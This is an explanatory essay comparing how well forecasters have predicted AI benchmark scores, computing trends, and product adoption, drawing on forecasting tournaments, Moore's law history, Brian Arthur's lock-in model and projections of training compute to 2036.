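A forecaster who gives 9 percent to something that happens hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Four such surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of a mistake, but they aren't four separate failures, because better language models raised the scores on all of these tests. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four questions wrong.

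Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes. The hydrogen result shows that prices are not always easy to forecast, since the experts' figure was less than half the real price after only two years.

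The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

Individual participants, though, failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extension. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which suits both rules. The comparison also covers every subject, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have been more accurate on the AI questions.

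### Jacob Steinhardt's contest of 2021

Some of the participants knew that forecasters had recently underestimated AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had started a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt graded the first set of forecasts in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

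| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool software) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest began. Google published the new record, set by its language model Minerva, on the day the forecasts were due. Had it published a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have looked much better, but those for the following years would still have been badly wrong. The forecasters expected 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025, so Minerva reached roughly their 2025 level three years early.

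Hypermind's software was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a range of outcomes people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety's members gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50 percent in 2026.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the contest as showing that AI experts also underestimated progress. There is little evidence about experts for the first year, because Steinhardt had no recorded forecasts from them. He had only conversations with colleagues and his own surprise in 2021 at how much progress the forecasters expected on MATH.

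Steinhardt registered his own probabilities for June 2023, and they did well. The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he judged that Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score. Steinhardt also ranked the experts from the 2022 tournament above its superforecasters. He had to infer this from their forecasts for 2024, but later grading produced the same ranking.

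The superforecasters seem to have lacked information as well as being cautious. In the tournament's first stage, they gave a 95 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55 percent, when Minerva had just reached 50 percent or was about to. Steinhardt thought some of them had run out of time to account for the news. They later raised their forecasts.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

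Experts look better in an older set of forecasts. In 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers with three collaborators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports a response rate of 21 percent. Respondents estimated when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do them within a year if it chose to.

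Levermore (2023) graded 32 of these milestones in February 2023. The table gives the year by which the median researcher thought each task had a 50% chance of becoming feasible.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Win at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not by early 2023 |
| Win at *StarCraft* | 2021 | A program beat 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the champions |
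| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2022 | Not by early 2023 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person | 2023 | Disputed in early 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Done by early 2023 |
| Make a video from a photograph | 2026 | Done by early 2023 |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2026 | Done by early 2023 |

The researchers had the overall pace about right. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine of the 32 to happen by then, and he judged that ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and about 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

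The experts were less accurate about which tasks AI would achieve than about how many. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave every task the same 31 percent chance, would have scored (10/32) × (22/32) = 0.215, almost as good as the experts. Levermore rounded the experts' probabilities down, which put them at a disadvantage. But he also found that AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics, so much of the accuracy in the total came from errors that offset each other.

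The grades are also debatable. Levermore thought the true number of milestones reached could be anywhere from seven to 15. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader who had tried ChatGPT thought it already translated as well as a bilingual person, but doubted that any system transcribed speech as well as the best human transcribers.

The way the question was asked also changed the answers. The median researcher said AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song in ten years, but when researchers were asked how likely this was within ten years, their median answer was 27.5 percent. A grader could find the same group sensibly cautious or overconfident, depending on which answer they used.

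The researchers gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, by 2051. That forecast now looks much too late. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in 2025, although that is a different contest, for school pupils.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in either direction in a set of AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019.

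### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores and events in the wider world for the end of the year, which allows a more direct comparison between the two. The respondents were mostly followers of the site, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they expected faster AI progress than the tournament's participants did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

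Some people also gave a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
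| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On all five benchmarks, the median was closer to the result than a forecast of no change was. The ranges were also well calibrated, since on average 81 percent of them contained the result.

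Some of this accuracy was luck. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 24 percent while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 percent too low before the o3 announcement and about 10 percent too high after it, so the near-perfect overall figure partly reflects offsetting errors. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, which makes its scores hard to compare over the year.

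The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified is more serious than it looks, because forecasters expected a gain of 16 points and the actual gain was nine. But flaws in the benchmark may explain the error. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that AI systems often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct answer, a system that hadn't seen the expected solutions in training could score at most about 84 percent, so the forecast of 88 percent was very unlikely to come true.

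Among the quantities that grew quickly, forecasts were worst for revenue. The starting figure was out of date, and a better one for the end of 2024 would have been $6.4 billion. Many forecasters said they expected revenue to double or triple, which from $6.4 billion would mean $13 billion to $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Forecasters overestimated the change in public opinion, where assuming no change would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

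The survey also included questions about how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own systems. Forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons. All three rose. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are too few to judge their accuracy.

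Predictions of specific events have a middling record even a year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits (48 percent), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This hit rate can't be compared directly with the survey results, because classifying a median that is 12 points too low as a hit or a miss requires choosing a cut-off.

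### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a new panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP. Many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040, so far fewer of its forecasts can be graded yet. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) gives an early indication of their accuracy, reporting that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

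The panel's answers to one question can arguably be checked already. The panel was asked when AI would do better than superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of how well AI systems predict future events. The institute published the answers in February 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for what the superforecasters had said about AI. In July the institute announced that AI had matched superforecasters on the test.

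How AI systems compare with superforecasters on ForecastBench depends on the scoring. Half of the score comes from questions taken from prediction websites, and forecasters see the current market price when they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares these forecasters with someone who copies that price. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. An AI system could therefore match superforecasters on these questions by relying on the market price.

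### Extending the trend on MATH

Simple trend extension beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but it would have predicted MATH scores poorly because there was hardly any trend to extend in August 2021. A reader of *AI Forecasting One Year In* suggested looking at other benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. That rise would have predicted progress on MATH very well, but the reader chose LAMBADA after seeing the MATH result.

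By mid-2022 a forecaster had two record scores, 6.9 percent in August 2021 and 50.3 percent in June 2022. The rise of 43.4 points took about ten and a half months. There are at least three simple forecasts for June 2023:

- **No change:** 50.3 percent
- **The same number of points per month:** 50.3 + 43.4 × 12/10.5 = 99.9 percent
- **The same growth in the odds of a correct answer:** about 95 percent

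The third method extrapolates the odds, which keeps its forecasts below 100 percent. The odds rose 13.7-fold, from 0.074 to 1.01, a rate of about 20-fold per year. Another year at that rate would bring them to about 20 to 1, or 95 percent.

The actual score was 69.6 percent. Both trend forecasts were off by more than 25 percentage points, and even a forecast of no change was closer. Steinhardt and the Metaculus users did better than all three by thinking about where improvements might come from, such as larger models and more training on mathematical text. Two data points are a very weak basis for a trend, particularly when one of them is a sudden jump.

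### When the consensus expects a trend to break

The tournament's participants also forecast spending on the most expensive AI training run. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the growth rates they predicted with those in a model by Epoch AI.

| | Yearly growth in spending | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6–11% | 7 to 11 years |
| Experts | 6–20% | 4 to 13 years |
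| Epoch AI | 34–91% | 1 to 2½ years |

Some participants argued that costs had been steady at around $10 million. Others accepted that costs were rising but thought the increase couldn't last. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the tournament ended, probably cost about $60 million, though that estimate is uncertain.

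Expert consensus can be wrong even about a quantity that follows a steady trend, because forecasters must also judge whether the trend will last. In 2001, the chip industry's experts expected clock speeds to keep rising, just before the rise stopped. Many forecasters in 2022 doubted that AI spending would keep growing, but it did. A panel's median forecast of a trend includes the panel's opinion about when the trend will end, which can make the forecast less accurate than simply extrapolating the past data.

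### Benchmark scores and useful work

Even a panel that predicts benchmark scores perfectly might learn little about what AI can do for people. Epoch AI raises this objection about RE-Bench, on which the best system had passed the human experts' score by the end of 2025. The benchmark's seven tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on at once. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs in parallel, so a high score doesn't mean AI can do a researcher's work. The OpenAI and Google figures on employees' use of AI support this view.

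AI revenue grew about twice as much as some of the most bullish forecasters predicted. This is evidence against the view that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, since one would then expect customers to buy more slowly than the scores implied. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because companies also pay for tools they are only trying out, but its growth rules out the idea that AI was improving only on tests.

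Forecasters who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree widely about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, differ by decades on when AI will match people at most work, largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. In the 2025 survey, people who expected such AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Similarly, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100.

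## Why trends have been easier to forecast than products

The gap between benchmark scores and useful work has parallels in the earlier cases. The table compares all seven.

| Case | What people forecast | Lead time | Result | Who graded it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | 100 innovations by 2000 | Up to 33 years | About 45% right, but about 80% in computing | Albright's panel | Overconfidence, especially outside computing |
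| Moore's law and cost curves | Transistor counts, clock speeds, costs | Up to 20 years | Mostly close, except for clock speeds | Farmer and Lafond, for costs | Chips reached a power limit |
| Bell | Prices, chips, new kinds of computer | 5 to 22 years | Good on prices, too early on speech and videophones | Mostly Bell | Wrong device or date |
| Kurzweil | Computing power and its uses | Mostly 10 to 20 years | 7% to 86% right | Kurzweil, Luu, volunteers | Expected uses too early |
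| Driverless cars and AI radiology | Driverless services, software replacing radiologists | Mostly 1 to 5 years | Cars late, radiologists still in demand | Brooks, for cars | Image recognition was only part of the job |
| METR's trend and *AI 2027* | Task length, benchmark scores, events | About 1 year | Old trend too slow, scenario's numbers too fast | METR's later data, the scenario's authors | Misjudged the growth rate |
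| Panels on AI | Benchmark scores and milestones | Mostly 1 to 3 years | Too slow on mathematics in 2022, good on benchmarks for 2025 | Steinhardt, Levermore, Forecasting Research Institute, Epoch AI | Underestimated language models |

Comparisons within a row are more useful than comparisons between rows, which can't be ranked against each other because the lead times differ so much and several forecasters graded themselves. Bell did better on prices than on speech recognition, and extending the trend in image recognition would have worked better than believing the companies that promised driverless cars. But Kurzweil's forecast of computing power for 2019 failed as badly as his product forecasts, and *AI 2027* did worse on numbers than on products. Any explanation of why trends are usually easier to forecast should also account for these exceptions.

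### Rival methods and necessary conditions

Chipmakers can put more transistors on a chip in several ways, and the trend continues if any of them works well enough. But a driverless taxi has to be safe, legal, affordable and available where people want to go, all at once.

Some invented odds show how much this matters. Suppose a trend will continue if at least one of five rival methods works, and a product will succeed only if it meets all of five conditions. If the methods are independent of each other, and so are the conditions:

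- **Five methods, each with a 30 percent chance:** 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, so there is an 83 percent chance that at least one works.
- **Five conditions, each with an 80 percent chance:** 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so there is a 33 percent chance that the product meets them all.

A forecaster could therefore be right to bet on the trend while doubting that each individual method will work. They could also be right to bet against the product even if they think each condition is likely to be met.

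Real methods and conditions are rarely independent. Suppose the next decade has an even chance of being good or bad for technology. In a good decade, each method has a 50 percent chance of working and each condition has a 95 percent chance of being met. In a bad decade, those chances fall to 10 and 65 percent. The averages are still 30 and 80 percent, but the combined chances move closer together.

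| | Independent | Partly linked | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one method works | 83% | 69% | 30% |
| The product meets every condition | 33% | 44% | 80% |

In the last column, the product forecast is more likely to come true than the trend forecast. Dependence can also favor the trend. If companies move money and engineers from a failing method to a promising one, the trend's chance rises above 83 percent. A product's chance falls below 33 percent when its conditions conflict, as when extra sensors make a car safer but more expensive.

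Chipmakers have replaced one method with another several times. Mollick (2006) counts at least 11 *logic families*, or ways of building a chip's circuits, in use by the 1970s. Nearly all turned out to have a flaw that limited how complex a chip could be, but one, known as MOS, was enough to keep the trend going. Engineers expected the usual method of printing circuits with light to stop working by the mid-1980s. Some companies developed expensive alternatives that they didn't need, because the old method kept improving.

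The trend Moore forecast in 1975 held even though a product he was relying on failed. He expected the charge-coupled device, a new kind of memory, to use the space on a chip so fully that by about 1980 cleverer design could add little more. The devices failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. The contribution from clever design shrank almost immediately, so chips had fewer components than he had forecast, but the number still doubled about every two years.

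Clock speeds fit the last column of the table. Engineers had several ways to make transistors switch faster, but all of them hit the same power limit. Total computing performance kept rising because manufacturers could use more processors instead.

Substitution is better at explaining why a trend continues than how fast it moves. It gives no reason to expect METR's task lengths to double every 207 days rather than every 89. It also applies to some product forecasts, so the number of ways a forecast can come true seems to matter more than whether it is about a trend or a product. Anyone who predicted in 1970 that people would make video calls could be proved right by Skype, FaceTime or Zoom, whereas AT&T needed people to buy its Picturephone.

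### Roadmaps and investment

A forecast can also help make itself come true. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, Moore used his law to direct research, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to the law's schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment in time. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the national and international roadmaps that laid out what to work on and by when. A shared timetable reduces the risk that a supplier will finish a machine years before anybody can use it.

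Mollick gives much of the credit to competition from Japan. Customers chose memory chips mainly by price. The first company to sell a new generation could quickly increase production and lower its costs, while latecomers had to match its falling prices while their own costs were still higher. From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government spent about $250 million on a joint research programme with five electronics companies.

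The effect showed in the next generation, the 64K memory chip. American manufacturers tried to include techniques they would need for the generation after that, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that without the Japanese companies, the generation would have come out late and the trend would have slowed. Companies now lost business if they fell behind the usual pace or tried to get too far ahead of it.

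The first ten or fifteen years of Moore's law are harder to explain this way. Moore told Mollick of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." Mollick finds that people didn't closely identify the industry's pace with the law until the mid-1980s, when the number of components on a chip had been growing for about 25 years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Moore designed the law as a business tool, unless he used it inside his own companies long before the rest of the industry did.

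Writers still disagree about how much Moore's law drove the progress it predicted. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* presents it as a self-fulfilling prophecy that was not inevitable. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes the opposing view that something in the technology itself must be responsible, because costs have also fallen exponentially for solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond's data partly support this view, since the costs of many products fell at fairly steady rates and it is unlikely that all of them had a roadmap like the chip industry's. But falling costs elsewhere don't show that chips would have improved as fast without a roadmap.

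Neither a roadmap nor money was enough. The roadmap's 2001 edition had targets for clock speeds as well as transistor counts, and the same companies worked towards both. AT&T spent heavily on the Picturephone, and several companies spent years on driverless cars before giving up.

Chipmakers' investment could pay off through almost any product that used chips. If home computers had failed, better chips would still have been useful in telephones or cars. AT&T's investment in the Picturephone, by contrast, depended on demand for one device with one use. Broad demand probably kept investment in chips going even as many products failed, so forecasters who extended the trend could be right without knowing which products would succeed.

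### Brian Arthur's competing technologies

Steady investment can make it likely that some product will succeed, but it can still be hard to predict which one. The economist Brian Arthur explained why with a simple model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers, and each gets better as more people adopt it. Economists call this *increasing returns*. It can happen because manufacturers learn from experience or because a product such as a telephone is more useful when other people have one.

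The model has equal numbers of two kinds of buyer, R and S, who arrive in random order. R buyers start out preferring A, and S buyers start out preferring B. Each buyer chooses whichever technology has the higher payoff on arrival:

payoff = starting value + (benefit per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters)

Suppose R buyers initially value A 9 points more than B, S buyers value B 9 points more than A, and each earlier adopter of either one adds 2 points to its value. At first, R buyers choose A and S buyers choose B. If chance puts A five buyers ahead, it gains 10 points over B, which outweighs the S buyers' preference. From then on, everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing, which Arthur calls *lock-in*. B can win in the same way.

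Before lock-in, A's lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like a running count of heads minus tails. It takes 25 buyers on average for one technology to get five ahead. A forecaster who knew everything except the order in which buyers would arrive could be certain that one technology would take the market, but could only guess which one.

The odds need not be even. If the S buyers preferred B so strongly that A had to be ten ahead before they switched, A's chance of winning would be 5 / (5 + 10), or one in three. Without increasing returns, when popularity makes no difference or makes a technology more expensive, a forecaster can predict that Arthur's two technologies will each end up with about half the market. One of his examples is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive with use because builders run out of good places for dams.

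Arthur defines a "small event" as anything the observer doesn't know about, so the uncertainty depends partly on what the forecaster knows. In the even example, someone who waited until A was three buyers ahead could give it an 80 percent chance of winning. This may be why product forecasts can improve so much at short lead times. In 1997, Bell and Gray listed several separate devices, but in 2007, when the iPhone was already on sale, Bell described the smartphone well.

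The model simplifies by assuming that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and that buyers don't consider what later buyers will choose. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if their improvements level off. In the published version of the paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that people's expectations about which technology will win can make lock-in stronger.

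His historical examples illustrate the model more than they test it. He suggests that petrol cars overtook steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898 because one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and he cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a modern steam car could match a petrol car on weight and fuel cost. The study's finding makes his account plausible, but there is no way to test whether steam would otherwise have won.

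Forecasters of a platform trend can often ignore this kind of competition. Arthur mentions that silicon was competing with gallium arsenide for use in fast chips, but a forecast of the price of computing could be right whichever material won.

Arthur's model fits the cases where forecasters foresaw a use but named the wrong product. Gates expected the web to become a platform for software, but worried about a browser that soon lost most of its users. The model doesn't explain the driverless car forecasts, where the main problem was that all the companies were late. Most of Kurzweil's mistakes were also about dates, so increasing returns can explain only some of the difficulty of forecasting products.

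### Electrification and the spread of AI

Delays are easier to explain if we look at a technology's *complements*, the economists' term for the other things that have to change before people can use it well. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why productivity had grown so slowly during a wave of innovation in microelectronics and communications. He compared computers with the electric motors that replaced steam power in factories.

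At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the overhead shafts that carried power to the machines. According to Buteau's summary of David's argument, *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, this produced almost no measurable gain. The gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Factories no longer needed the heavy shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Someone who predicted the price of electric motors perfectly would still have had to predict when companies would rebuild their factories.

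Some critics replied that electrification and computerisation have little in common. David defended the comparison in a later paper, *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. The forecasting lesson depends less on that comparison, because other products also had to wait for complements. Picturephones needed extra wiring and other subscribers, and radiology software needed someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

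The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the development of products and from their spread. For example, a language model is a method, and a code editor that uses one is a product. He argues that tests of a model don't show whether the products built with it are useful.

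In an essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report on about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a criminal will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are harder to check for safety. They also cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. A hospital might take years to approve a program that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals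 using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

These figures show that AI can spread quickly among individuals, but not how often they use it or what difference it makes. A doctor who checks one treatment plan a month counts as a user just as much as one who checks every plan. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since a technology can reach most people in a profession long before it changes how the profession works. AI Futures Project also accepts that industry faces more barriers, because companies may need robots and refitted factories.

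Complements explain much of the difference between cases. A chatbot runs on devices people already own, as FaceTime did, and AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. Driverless taxis need permits, depots and support staff in every city, and they spread more slowly than their makers predicted. But a product's complements are much easier to list after it has failed than before.

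Demand can be hard to predict even when nothing prevents people from adopting a product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not happen. They conclude that it is hard to predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone.

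### Vague claims and surviving trends

Even if all of this is true, trends may only seem easier to forecast. Forecasters may state trends more broadly, and people may remember mainly the trends that lasted.

Moore's law is a good example of broad wording. Moore himself wrote that people came to use the name for almost anything in the chip industry that forms a straight line on a graph of exponential growth. The doubling time changed as well. Popular articles often gave it as 18 months, but none of the writers Mollick asked could trace that figure to its source. When he measured the density of memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, it had doubled about every 26 months. The different versions imply very different amounts of progress in ten years:

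- **Every 12 months (Moore in 1965):** about 1,000-fold
- **Every 18 months (popular articles):** about 100-fold
- **Every 24 months (Moore in 1975):** 32-fold
- **Every 26 months (Mollick's measurement):** about 25-fold

Anyone who predicted only that "Moore's law will continue" could claim success with any of these. The measure also changed, from the number of components on the chips that were cheapest to make, to the density of memory chips, and later to processor speed.

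Even the famous graph of the trend left out some of the evidence. Moore's 1975 version has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he wanted to show the most complex chips that manufacturers could make economically, and he found none from those years that came close to that limit. His Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without making this clear, so readers saw almost 20 years of smooth growth. Mollick could not find exact counts for the missing chips, but he concludes from Moore's explanation that they would have fallen below the line.

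Vague wording can't fully explain why trend forecasts have done better, though. Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components and the transistor counts in the 2001 roadmap were precise numbers with dates. Farmer and Lafond applied one fixed rule to every technology and counted all the errors. But vagueness probably did help the product forecasts in *AI 2027*, which were loosely worded and did better than its numerical ones.

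Survivorship bias is harder to rule out. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies. Even if a forecast of falling costs would have failed for all 13, it would have been right for 80 percent of the 66. That is a good record, but the database may include too many successful products, and it is much easier to predict that costs will fall than how fast.

People's memories may distort the record of product forecasts in the opposite direction. Ballmer's remark about the iPhone is famous because it was so wrong, and few people repeat a dull product forecast that came true. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had read many old predictions, concludes that futurists are better at predicting what will be technically feasible than which products will sell. The post describes this as an impression, and a commenter warns that picking old predictions unsystematically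 may leave only the brilliant and the ridiculous ones.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would start with old documents that forecast both trends and products. Researchers would choose the documents without looking at how the forecasts turned out and extract every forecast, including those about trends that later stopped. They would then pair trend forecasts with product forecasts made at about the same time and with the same lead time.

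The two forecasts in each pair should be equally precise. "Between 10 and 20 million transistors per chip in 2005" could go with "between 10 and 20 million households with a videophone in 2005", but not with "videophones will be common". Equal precision is not enough, because the same range can be easy to hit for one quantity and hard for another. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for transistors imply that a ten-year cost forecast has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.5 of the true cost, but only about a 16 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.2. Researchers could therefore make trends look easy or hard to forecast by choosing the width of the range.

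Researchers would therefore also have to match trend and product forecasts by their *prior odds*, the chance that a sensible person would have given each forecast before studying the subject. These odds shouldn't come from someone who has already seen the trend, because that would cancel out the advantage the researchers want to measure. Ideally they would come from polls taken at the time, but such polls are rare. If trend forecasts then came true more often than product forecasts with the same prior odds, easier questions could not explain the difference.

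Such a study would also need about 170 forecasts of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 45 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need more if many of the forecasts depended on the same events, as those about language models did.

None of the graders in the seven cases made this comparison. Mullins applied the same rule to trend extensions and expert opinions, but the two sets of forecasts came from different documents and covered different subjects. Arb rated the difficulty of each science fiction writer's predictions, which is a rough substitute for prior odds. But it compared predictions about what technology could do with predictions about its effects on society, not trends with products.

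AI Digest's survey about 2025 allows a closer comparison in some ways, because the same people answered all the questions at the same time. Their ranges for AI revenue and for public concern about technology contained the result less often than their benchmark ranges did on average, so they were more overconfident on those two questions. But two questions are a very small sample, and neither asked whether a particular product would succeed.

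## Forecasts of AI for the decade to 2036

It is too early to grade any forecast for 2036. AI forecasters can extend several platform trends, some steeper than any in Farmer and Lafond's data, but most of the data series are short.

### Computing power, electricity and prices

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold. Over ten years, fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by about a million, and sixfold growth by about 60 million.

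Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. The cost of a leading training run rises about 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, which together imply about 5.2-fold annual growth in compute. Spending can't rise at that rate for a decade, because a run that cost $100 million in 2026 would cost about $28 trillion in 2036, close to the yearly output of the US economy. If budgets stopped growing now, better chips alone would raise training compute about 54-fold by 2036. The plausible range for growth by 2036 is therefore from tens of times to millions of times, depending mainly on how much investors will spend.

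Chip supply also limits the growth of training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. Leading companies can sustain that difference only by using a larger share of the world's chips or training for longer. If both trends continue and training runs don't get longer, a company whose biggest run used a thousandth of the world's new chips in 2026 would need all the new chips in 2036.

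Epoch AI expects the top companies to reach this limit gradually, as they take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. Total production would then have to speed up to maintain their growth, although companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and buildings.

Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and on that trend runs will reach about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than that are uneconomic. Without the contribution from longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

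Epoch AI still expects growth to continue until 2030. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Owen (2025) judges that companies can overcome shortages of data, electricity and money. The full report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, names a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It also considers automated research, which could speed up growth. Google DeepMind commissioned the work, though Epoch AI says the conclusions are the authors' own.

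Epoch AI judged in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that electricity may become scarce first, followed by chip manufacturing. It later projected that AI data centres would reach more than 50 gigawatts in the United States by 2030, up from an estimated 5 when the projection was made, and more than 100 worldwide. Fifty gigawatts is almost 5 percent of American generating capacity, and another tenfold rise over the following five years would require almost half of that capacity.

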